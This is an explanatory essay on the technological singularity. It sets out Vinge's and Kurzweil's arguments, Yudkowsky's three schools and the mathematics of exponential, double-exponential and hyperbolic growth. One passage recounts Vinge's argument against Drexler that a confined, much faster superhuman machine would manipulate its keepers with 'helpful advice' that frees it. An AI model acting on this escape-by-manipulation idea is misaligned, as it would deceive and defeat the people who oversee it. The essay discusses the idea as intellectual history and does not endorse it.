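# The technological singularity: a future said to be beyond prediction, argued from the growth of computing

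## What the singularity is said to be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that present models no longer describe it. Most writers expect that intelligence to run on computers, though some expect it to come from people closely linked to computers or from improved brains. The best-known defenders offer dates, mostly before 2050, which they get by extrapolating the fall in the price of computation. Critics doubt that the event will happen, that the dates are right, or that cheaper computing has much to do with either.

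The word in this sense goes back to an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, set down his memories of a friend of twenty-five years, a mathematician who had worked on set theory, quantum theory, the theory of games and the first electronic computers. "One conversation", he recalled, centred on the acceleration of technology and on changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. (In mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no limit at all, not even infinity. Both men knew the term, but nothing in the passage shows whether Ulam meant it technically.)

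That single sentence gives little support to what came later. It is Ulam's paraphrase, and he doesn't make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, says von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, which is more than Ulam wrote. The preceding sentence in Ulam's memoir is about von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, although Ulam writes elsewhere in the memoir that von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata.

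Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to spread the term, wrote that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Von Neumann's own writing from the time fits this reading. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for the magazine Fortune, described a crisis of ordinary technology on a planet of fixed size. He argued that industry had been able to expand from the mid-eighteenth to the early twentieth century because there was always more territory, and that the room was now running out.

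### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, people used "the singularity" for several quite different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these into three schools in a 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The school of *accelerating change* argues that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in the past, while each technological advance speeds up later ones. In its strong form, the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which people can extend to predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive, including artificial intelligence. Its chief advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who holds that computing gets cheaper at an accelerating rate.

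Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that greater-than-human minds put the future beyond our models. Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so a smarter kind of mind would make a different kind of future. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A person who could always predict its next move would have to play chess at its level. The school's label comes from black holes, where the event horizon is the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing. Eden thinks the word "singularity" also came to this debate from black holes, not from mathematics.

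The third school, the *intelligence explosion*, is that of the statistician I. J. Good and later the philosopher David Chalmers, and it concerns machines that design better machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can be used to develop technology that raises it further. Yudkowsky, who counts himself in this school, compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

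These claims need different evidence. Accelerating change depends on the hardware trends, because its predicted dates will be wrong if those trends change. The event horizon rests on unpredictability and needs no trend, since a single mind well above the human level would be enough, whenever and however somebody built it. Vinge used the hardware trend only to estimate when the event would happen. The intelligence explosion depends on the returns to research, meaning how much technical improvement a given increase in research effort yields. Cheap hardware would help, but the argument doesn't require smooth growth in computing.

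According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to make a forecast for 2099. The event horizon school objects that no one can predict what such machines will do. The intelligence explosion school objects that the trend would no longer hold, because the researchers would then think at the speed of transistors.

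Not everyone divides the subject this way. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, including the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow, though he found the same three main groupings. Eden instead treats acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence as three ingredients that every careful account shares. This works for the core claims but not for the strong ones, which include the dated forecasts.

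### Moore's law, price-performance and the logarithmic chart

*Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described the pattern in 1965 from only a handful of data points, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), which stresses that it is a long-run observation, not a law of nature. The doubling continued partly because chipmakers organised their research around expecting it and then competed to meet it, according to *Moore's Law*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE.

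*Price-performance* is a different quantity, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. For a long time it rose along with the number of transistors per chip because, as IEEE notes, each transistor became cheaper as that number grew. But a chip with twice the transistors at twice the price satisfies Moore's law without making any transistor cheaper. Price-performance can also be measured for machines without chips. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) mentions another trend, Koomey's law, under which the number of computations per joule of energy has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. An argument that moves from one of these measures to another has to justify that step.

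Nearly every chart in this debate has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten (one *order of magnitude*). Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* uses such an axis for the years 1971 to 2021. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade and about 34-million-fold in fifty years. On an ordinary axis, it would reach only 3% of its final height after forty years, so the chart would look flat until a steep rise at the end. On a logarithmic axis, the same numbers form a straight line that climbs one and a half orders of magnitude per decade.

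On a logarithmic chart, a straight line means a constant doubling time. The line bends upwards if the doubling time is shrinking and downwards if it is getting longer. But such a chart makes rough data look neat, because on an axis that covers seven and a half orders of magnitude, an error of a factor of two moves a point by about 4% of the chart's height.

Intelligence, unlike transistors, doesn't come in countable units, and Walsh points out that measuring it on a logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into linear growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a real example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo ratings, the usual scale for chess, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially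 in odds. Both descriptions are correct, and it is unclear which one should count as the rate of progress.

### Shapes of growth

Let W be the thing that grows: knowledge, computing power, or ability on some scale. The simplest way to write "progress feeds on itself" is

dW/dt = W^a

The left side is the amount W gains per unit of time. The exponent *a* sets how strongly that gain depends on the present level of W. If W doubles, the gain doubles when *a* is 1, quadruples when *a* is 2, and rises by about 41% when *a* is one half.

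When *a* is less than 1, W grows more slowly than exponentially. With *a* = ½, for instance, it grows as the square of time. When *a* equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When *a* is greater than 1, growth is *hyperbolic*, and W becomes infinite at a finite date.

If *a* = 2 and W starts at 1, then W grows at the rate W², and 1/W falls at a steady rate of 1 per unit of time. It reaches zero at t = 1, where W = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite. W takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. For any exponent above 1, W becomes infinite at t = 1/(a − 1). This date is later when *a* is closer to 1, with t = 10 for *a* = 1.1 and t = 100 for *a* = 1.01.

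*Double-exponential* growth falls in the narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and no choice of *a* produces it. Its doubling time shrinks exponentially, but *W* stays finite at every date. One rule that produces it is dW/dt = W(1 + log W), with the natural logarithm, which Sandberg takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's models. In the table, all three kinds of growth start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate.

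| Time t | Exponential, dW/dt = W | Double-exponential, dW/dt = W(1 + log W) | Hyperbolic, dW/dt = W² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |
| 3 | 20.1 | about 194 million | no value |

The double exponential stays finite at every date, even though it looks explosive by t = 3. Its doublings get shorter too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The tenth takes about 0.09 units, compared with 0.001 for the hyperbola. Squaring the logarithm in the rule is enough to make the curve reach infinity, at about t = 1.57.

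In the row for t = 0.5, the three columns are still close together, so nobody can tell from noisy early measurements which curve they belong to. Ord warns of a similar problem in detecting an intelligence explosion, because the long-run behaviour depends on small differences near these borders and the available measurements of machine ability are rough.

The same is true of growth that will eventually stop. An *S-curve* grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard equation, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to W's share of the ceiling. When W is at one hundredth of the ceiling, the rate is 1% below its starting value, a drop too small to notice in real data. When W reaches half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half.

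### Why the word is usually a metaphor

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function stops being well defined, as 1/(1 − t) does at t = 1. Walsh observes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, and that an exponential such as 2^t has no such point, since its value and slope are finite at every date. He calls this a quibble, but it means that forecasters cannot get a date from an exponential curve alone. Every stretch of the curve has the same shape, and the "knee" where it seems to take off moves whenever someone rescales the axis. Forecasters therefore have to bring in a threshold from elsewhere, such as an estimate of the computing power of a human brain.

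Some models do reach infinity, but hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" last among his nine meanings and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible; Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it. Both compare the case with physics, where a singularity in the equations marks where a theory stops applying. Several authors, for example, fitted human population to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and claimed a good match over a long stretch of history. But population stopped following the curve in 1970, before the predicted date.

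Some growth theorists reject any model with an exponent above 1 because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which they hold is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model of a complicated process needn't hold for all time. A model with a singularity could still fit present and near-future growth better than an exponential does, until something it leaves out takes over. This seems right, so an infinity in an equation neither refutes nor establishes a forecast of runaway progress.

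A measure of AI progress can even go to infinity harmlessly. Ord imagines measuring an AI system by its mean time between failures. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on some set of tasks, that number goes to infinity, while the share of right answers reaches 100%. The system may still be poor at all other tasks.

A technological singularity does not require growth to speed up. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below it. People are bad at telling apart levels of ability well below their own, so for a long time the machines seem to make no progress. Then they pass through the fairly narrow human range and keep improving at the same rate.

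## Vinge: greater-than-human minds put the future beyond our models

Vernor Vinge expected the singularity to bring much faster progress, but he attributed the future's unpredictability to minds more able than ours, not to speed. Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He encountered the idea as a writer, more than twenty-five years before the essay that spread the term.

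Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. The online article *Vinge's Law* reprints a passage from his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in which he recalls attempting something similar. John Campbell, the magazine's editor, rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that plain extrapolation of technology had led him to a point where extrapolation fails. He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could.

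Vinge said in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In January 1983 he published a 900-word opinion piece in Omni magazine, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* gives as the earliest printed use. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

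Vinge's comparison is with the centre of a black hole, although Yudkowsky later named this school after the event horizon. Vinge kept to the image of the centre. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (September 2005), he described a singularity in physics as a place where the rules profoundly change and one in mathematics as a place where some regularity is lost, and neither description requires anything to become infinite.

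### The argument of the 1993 essay

Ten years after the Omni piece, Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the original version of the essay quoted earlier, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Its argument has five steps.

1. Science could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks could wake up together with their users. Links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human brain.
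2. Computers, networks and close links all depend on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades.
3. Superhuman intelligence should therefore arrive within thirty years.
4. Once such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent beings at ever shorter intervals.
5. People will then have to discard their old models of the world.

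Vinge gave fixed dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by these dates in 2003 and 2010.

He also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) called this breadth one of the strongest arguments that the singularity is likely. By then he had added another route, in which processors and sensors spread through everyday objects until the whole system is intelligent. But the routes are not independent. In notes added to the essay in 2003, Vinge observed that improving the brain also depends indirectly on computer hardware. A stall in hardware would slow progress on all the routes at once, so having several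 is weaker grounds for confidence than it seems.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Nothing like a singularity followed, so he must have had a higher standard in mind for greater-than-human intelligence. His 2010 definition describes creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

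Step 3 depends on a premise that isn't in the list: people will build superhuman intelligence once they can. Vinge supplied it later in the essay, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing it only ensures someone else gets there first. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued from incentives and gave no historical cases as support.

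### Why superhumanity and not speed

Speed and superhumanity overlap in Vinge's essay. He wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and his main comparison with animals begins with speed. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would take us into a regime as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

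Taken alone, this passage would support only the weaker conclusion that people could fall hopelessly behind. If very fast progress still came from human minds, people could understand any given result with enough time to study it. Vinge disagreed with von Neumann on this point. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann had also foreseen an unknowable situation, but as the result of technology becoming very advanced. Vinge expected it because technology would create something smarter than a human being, and the "creative impetus" would no longer come from us.

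The reasoning seems to be that anyone who forecasts a society has to guess what its most capable members will want and what they will think of. Forecasters can use their own minds as a rough model as long as those members are human, but not when those members are far more intelligent than the forecasters. Vinge made the same point in 2010 when he contrasted the singularity with the Industrial Revolution and the invention of agriculture. Both changed the world enormously, but the intelligence of "the top players" afterwards was not beyond that of the people before.

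In the 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a *hard takeoff*, in which the change takes a few hundred hours, from a *soft takeoff*, in which it takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He counted both as the singularity, which confirms that speed was not what made the future unpredictable in his view. Speed mattered to him mainly for safety, since people can plan for a soft takeoff and experiment as it unfolds, while a hard one would be more like an avalanche.

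Vinge described what would come after the singularity through comparisons, nearly all of them with animals. He wrote that the new machines would be no more our tools than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events past that point are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". These comparisons separate ability from speed, because a flatworm wouldn't understand opera at any speed. But they assume that a superhuman mind would differ from ours in the way ours differs from an animal's. Humans have language, mathematics and general theories, which flatworms lack. A smarter mind might have something equally important that we lack, or it might only use the same tools better. Vinge did not argue for the first possibility, and he admitted in the essay that he had "only analogies to point to".

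The unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. Vinge told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is unknowable to people on our side of it. In 2010 he reported that some enthusiasts hoped people who became smarter themselves would find the transition as easy to navigate as earlier revolutions. He wasn't reassured, and doubted that such a sudden change would be safe. In 1998 he restated his position for a group of critics, some of whom doubted that an event can be defined by what its forecasters fail to foresee.

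Vinge did think people could predict something about the years before the singularity. In 1993 he expected new ideas to become commonplace sooner, and automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. The final step might surprise even the researchers who took it, because they would have thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

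### The opaque wall

According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect. Authors of "hard" science fiction try to write specific stories about what technology may do, and from the 1960s onwards more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place incomprehensible beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. He wrote in the 1993 essay that even interplanetary empires, and not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to posthuman times.

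Science fiction writers have had to work around their inability to model greater-than-human minds. Vinge wrote in *Omni* that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between for its world to remain intelligible. He told Blaschke that in his novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, he instead divided the galaxy into zones that limit how far progress can go. Other authors keep their superhuman characters offstage, in disguise, or still in childhood.

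*Vinge's Law* states, in Yudkowsky's wording, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors have some ways around this. The novelist Larry Niven noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose, so a fast mind is fairly easy to portray. A mind that thinks of things the author never could is much harder to portray, and extra writing time doesn't help.

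The wall is weak evidence about the real future. The people who ran into it had already accepted that superhuman intelligence was coming, so it can't also be a reason to expect it. A novelist also needs far more detail than a forecaster does, including motives and conversations. The same article points out that people may be unable to predict a smarter agent's exact actions and still predict that it will reach its goals. For example, someone playing a stronger chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move.

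### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge drew his distinction between two kinds of superhuman intelligence while arguing with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In reply, Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house with limited access to data, whose masters outside think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

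Vinge used the term *weak superhumanity* for a mind that thinks as a human does, only much faster. He guessed that such a mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years of thought at a million times human speed. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that any mind that stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

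*Strong superhumanity* is a different and more capable kind of mind, and speeding up a human one would not produce it. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight". Running the mind a million times faster would fit those years into less than nine hours, but nobody expects human insight to result. He adds that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

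The dog example supports Vinge's central point better than the comparison with natural selection does, because it changes the speed of a mind while keeping its kind fixed. Speed cannot make up for a missing ability. But the example doesn't show that humans are missing one. Humans write down what they learn and build on it, so a thousand years of human thought does produce insights that the first generation lacked. A weakly superhuman mind could therefore be very hard to forecast in practice, much as von Neumann feared of technology in general, while its discoveries would remain within human understanding. To argue that the future is beyond us in principle, Vinge needs strongly superhuman minds that differ from ours in the way ours differ from dogs'.

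Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity is hard to describe, but in the final part of the essay he predicted some of its features. Such beings would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of their egos, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil wouldn't fit such a world because they assume isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

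These are predictions about the world after the singularity. Vinge even recommended thinking about strong superhumanity as the way to get "our best guesses" about that world. This is hard to reconcile with his most sweeping statement, made to the writer Kevin Kelly and reprinted in a profile by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity. In his 2005 slides, he described what comes beyond as "less knowable" than before, which is easier to defend and consistent with his making predictions.

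### What the hardware curve contributes

Vinge uses the hardware trend in step 2 of his argument and to date step 3, but not in the later steps. If computers took three hundred years to match the brain, his range of 2005 to 2030 would be wrong, but his reasons for thinking that superhuman minds would put the future beyond our models would be the same.

Vinge treated the level of hardware, though not its trend, as close to a precondition for human-equivalent intelligence. He wrote that it is probably foolish to expect such intelligence from machines until they are as powerful as a human brain. He allowed one far-fetched exception, a mind that runs on weaker hardware and thinks very slowly.

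Vinge also expected the software to come later than sufficient hardware. Writing it would be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. In August 1992, the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence covers almost the same years. If software comes later, his range works only if hardware matches the brain well before 2032, and he did not estimate how long the software would take.

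Vinge later warned others against extrapolating in this way, telling computer professionals in his *Talk for USENIX'05* (April 2005) not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He offered several scenarios instead. In one, the growth of hardware ends in collapse, in another it levels off, and in a third it continues long enough to produce the singularity.

### How Vinge thought it could fail

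Vinge considered several ways in which superhuman machines might never arrive. In 1993 he asked what people should expect to see if the singularity were not coming, and began with the brain's computing power. One minority at the 1992 workshop believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

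If computing power doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years, or ten doublings, and an increase of ten orders of magnitude would take about 66 years, or 33 doublings. Yet Vinge said that under the second estimate we might *never* see a singularity. He reasoned that each generation of chips is more complex to design than the one before, so designers can keep up only if they automate more of their own work, and machines far below the brain may be unable to take it over. Hardware would then stop improving long before the 33 doublings were complete. If this was right, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s.

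He expected the same outcome if either of two well-known critics of machine intelligence was right. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought does things that no computation can do. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Vinge treated the two objections alike, but Penrose's is the more serious one for his argument, because it implies that some human abilities may stay out of reach of any computer. If Searle is right, a machine might still outdo people at every task without understanding any of them, and its inventions would be just as hard for us to foresee. Neither objection rules out a biologically improved human brain.

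Vinge wrote that a world without a singularity would have very powerful hardware in which nothing ever "wakes up". People would probably see it as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. He noted that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969 and had named greater-than-human intelligence as one thing that would upset his prediction.

By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might be unable to organise the parts into a superhuman mind even with enough raw computing power. He expressed this half-jokingly as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add only the same amount to software's maximum effectiveness, so if hardware improved exponentially, software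 would improve only linearly.

Linear growth could still pass the human level eventually, but Vinge worried that hardware would stop improving because poor software would hold back the physics and materials research that better chips depend on. In his 2005 talks, he said the warning signs would be failures of large software projects and demand for hardware that lags behind Moore's law. He called such a future the "Age of Failed Dreams" in a 2007 talk, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2007).

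Vinge suggested getting around the problem by teaching a machine, or letting it develop as an embryo does, instead of specifying everything it does. In 2003 he listed the use of such biological models in massively parallel systems among the most important trends to watch, along with progress on large software projects. At USENIX in 2005 he mentioned neural nets as one of these methods. He said researchers had worked on them for a long time, and the hardware might now be good enough for them to produce results.

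## Kurzweil: computing gets cheaper at an accelerating rate

Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity mainly because of the hardware trend, whereas Vinge expected it for other reasons and used the trend to estimate when it would happen. Kurzweil built early systems for recognising print and speech, and later joined Google as a researcher. For more than twenty years he has defended the same two dates, 2029 for machines with human-level intelligence and 2045 for the singularity.

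### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described two ways in which progress in a technology speeds up further progress. First, engineers use the products of one stage to build the next, as when they design new chips on computers built with the previous chips. This alone would make progress exponential. Second, as computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on improving it, which makes the growth double-exponential.

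Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can sustain this growth, since each follows an S-curve, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. But he holds that when one technology nears its limit, engineers move to another that is still early in its own S-curve. A series of S-curves, each starting higher than the last, can look like one continuous exponential curve.

He also applies the law to every evolutionary process, from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion to the World Wide Web. He says the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. MIT Libraries (2011) quote the same figure from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. A rate that doubles every ten years gives about 14,800 years over a century. Kurzweil's number is presumably higher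 because he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up. Nobody can check either number, because there is no unit for progress in general. The law is strongest in information technology, where people can measure progress, and there it doesn't depend on his claim about biological evolution.

A common objection is that exponential growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on the tools that earlier stages produced and on the variety of ideas and market conditions around it, and that neither runs out in this way. He grants that matter and energy set a limit, but thinks it is a couple of centuries away. This is a good answer to the claim that growth must stop soon for lack of material, but it leaves open whether each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

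### Five technologies on one chart

Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The vertical axis is logarithmic and shows how many calculations per second (cps) $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. He preferred this measure to counting transistors because it also reflects improvements in how designers arrange a computer's work, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished.

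Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, named the five technologies on the chart, and his essay of the previous year gave a machine for each:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census
- relays, as in the wartime code-breaking machine Robinson
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
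- separate transistors, as in the machines behind the first space launches
- integrated circuits, as in the personal computer to which he dictated the essay

Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil therefore calls it the fifth paradigm, his word for a method of solving a problem, and expects a sixth. Because chips are flat, his candidate in 2001 was three-dimensional circuitry like the brain's, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

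The points curved upward. According to Kurzweil, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The one-year figure is shorter than the two years of Moore's law because he counted the speed of transistors as well as their number. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explained that chipmakers fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years and the transistors also run twice as fast, so power quadruples every two years, or doubles each year.

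In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called the chart the most important in the history of the technology business. He was most impressed that the Great Depression and two world wars had left no visible mark on it. The logarithmic axis makes this a little less striking, since a few lost years would barely show.

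Jurvetson also pointed out that the dots are the price-performance leaders of their day, and that lesser products would fall below them. The chart therefore depends on who chose the machines. Kurzweil drew on online timelines, magazine articles, histories of computing and data that Hans Moravec had collected, according to the source list for the 2005 version, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. A different selection would shift individual points, but it could hardly remove a rise of more than ten orders of magnitude. The upward bend is more sensitive to the selection, because it depends on a handful of early machines and on the slope of the last few years.

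The claim about successive technologies has less evidence to support it. Five technologies provide four examples of one replacing another, and we know about each replacement only in hindsight. These examples make a fifth replacement plausible, but they don't show that the next technology will be ready in time or improve as fast.

### The equations of 2005

Kurzweil turned the two feedback loops into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t time. The letters c₁ to c₄ stand for constants. The simpler model has two lines:

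V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The upper line makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The lower one makes the rate at which knowledge grows proportional to computing power. Putting one into the other gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

This is growth with an exponent of 1, so W grows exponentially, as W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is its starting value. V is a fixed multiple of W, so it grows at the same steady rate.

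To get the upward bend, Kurzweil added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, the power of each machine multiplied by the money spent on machines. Substituting as before gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t))

The solution is a double exponential because W's percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. That rate is everything that multiplies W on the right side of the equation above the solution. It contains e^(c₄t), so it rises exactly as fast as spending does. If spending doubles in ten years, the growth rate doubles too, and computing power takes half as long to double.

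Kurzweil calls the assumption V = c₁W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another. A better circuit and a better processor design that each double a computer's speed make it four times as fast together. But if V grew as W to the power 1.1, even the simpler model would reach infinity at a finite date. If V grew only as the square root of W, each advance in computing would need more new knowledge than the last, and without rising spending V would grow by only a constant amount each year. An exponent of exactly 1 is the border between these outcomes, and Kurzweil's appendix gives no measurement showing that computing has that exponent.

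If spending, N, grows exponentially, V also grows exponentially, at the same percentage rate, even when it rises only as the square root of W. So an economy that keeps spending more on computing could produce a long straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if improvements were getting steadily harder to find, but it would not produce the bend.

Kurzweil also assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing and spending together, so twice as many machines at the same speed bring twice as many discoveries. The equations leave out human researchers, although people did nearly all the designing over most of the period on the chart. This omission makes more sense in a description of the future, when machines might do the research, than in an explanation of the twentieth century.

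Finally, N has to keep growing. If it levelled off, the growth rate would stay constant, and the double exponential would become an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil expects N to keep growing because cheaper computing makes the whole economy richer, and he treats recessions as a weak cycle on top of the trend.

### Laws that reach infinity

Kurzweil knew that slightly different equations produce a true mathematical singularity, and he works through several in the appendix. If dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, knowledge grows slowly at first and then becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. He also includes the hyperbolic laws, down to "the modest" dW/dt = W².

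He rejects them all because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. The second reason is stronger, because finite resources would eventually stop a double exponential too, so they can't show which curve growth follows before it reaches the limit.

The appendix then reaches the double exponential by another route, a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network of n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil considers this too high. If the internet doubled in size, he says, its value to him would rise but wouldn't double. He takes each user's benefit to be proportional to log n, which makes the total n log n. Adding such a term to the growth of knowledge gives

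dW/dt = W + W ln W

This is the rule that Sandberg took from Moravec's models, and its solution is the middle column of the earlier table of growth. (Kurzweil prints the solution as exp(e^t), but the exact solution, starting from 1, is exp(e^t − 1), which is smaller by a constant factor.) If Kurzweil had followed Metcalfe and used W² for the extra term, knowledge would have become infinite at a finite date. Whether this version of the model has a singularity therefore depends on a judgement about the value of a larger network, which Kurzweil asserts in the appendix without deriving it.

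### The formula and its milestones

For his forecasts, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the machines on the chart. With S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it reads

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the power (year − 1900)/100 is zero, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the power is one, so the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, and $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00 = 3.4 per century.

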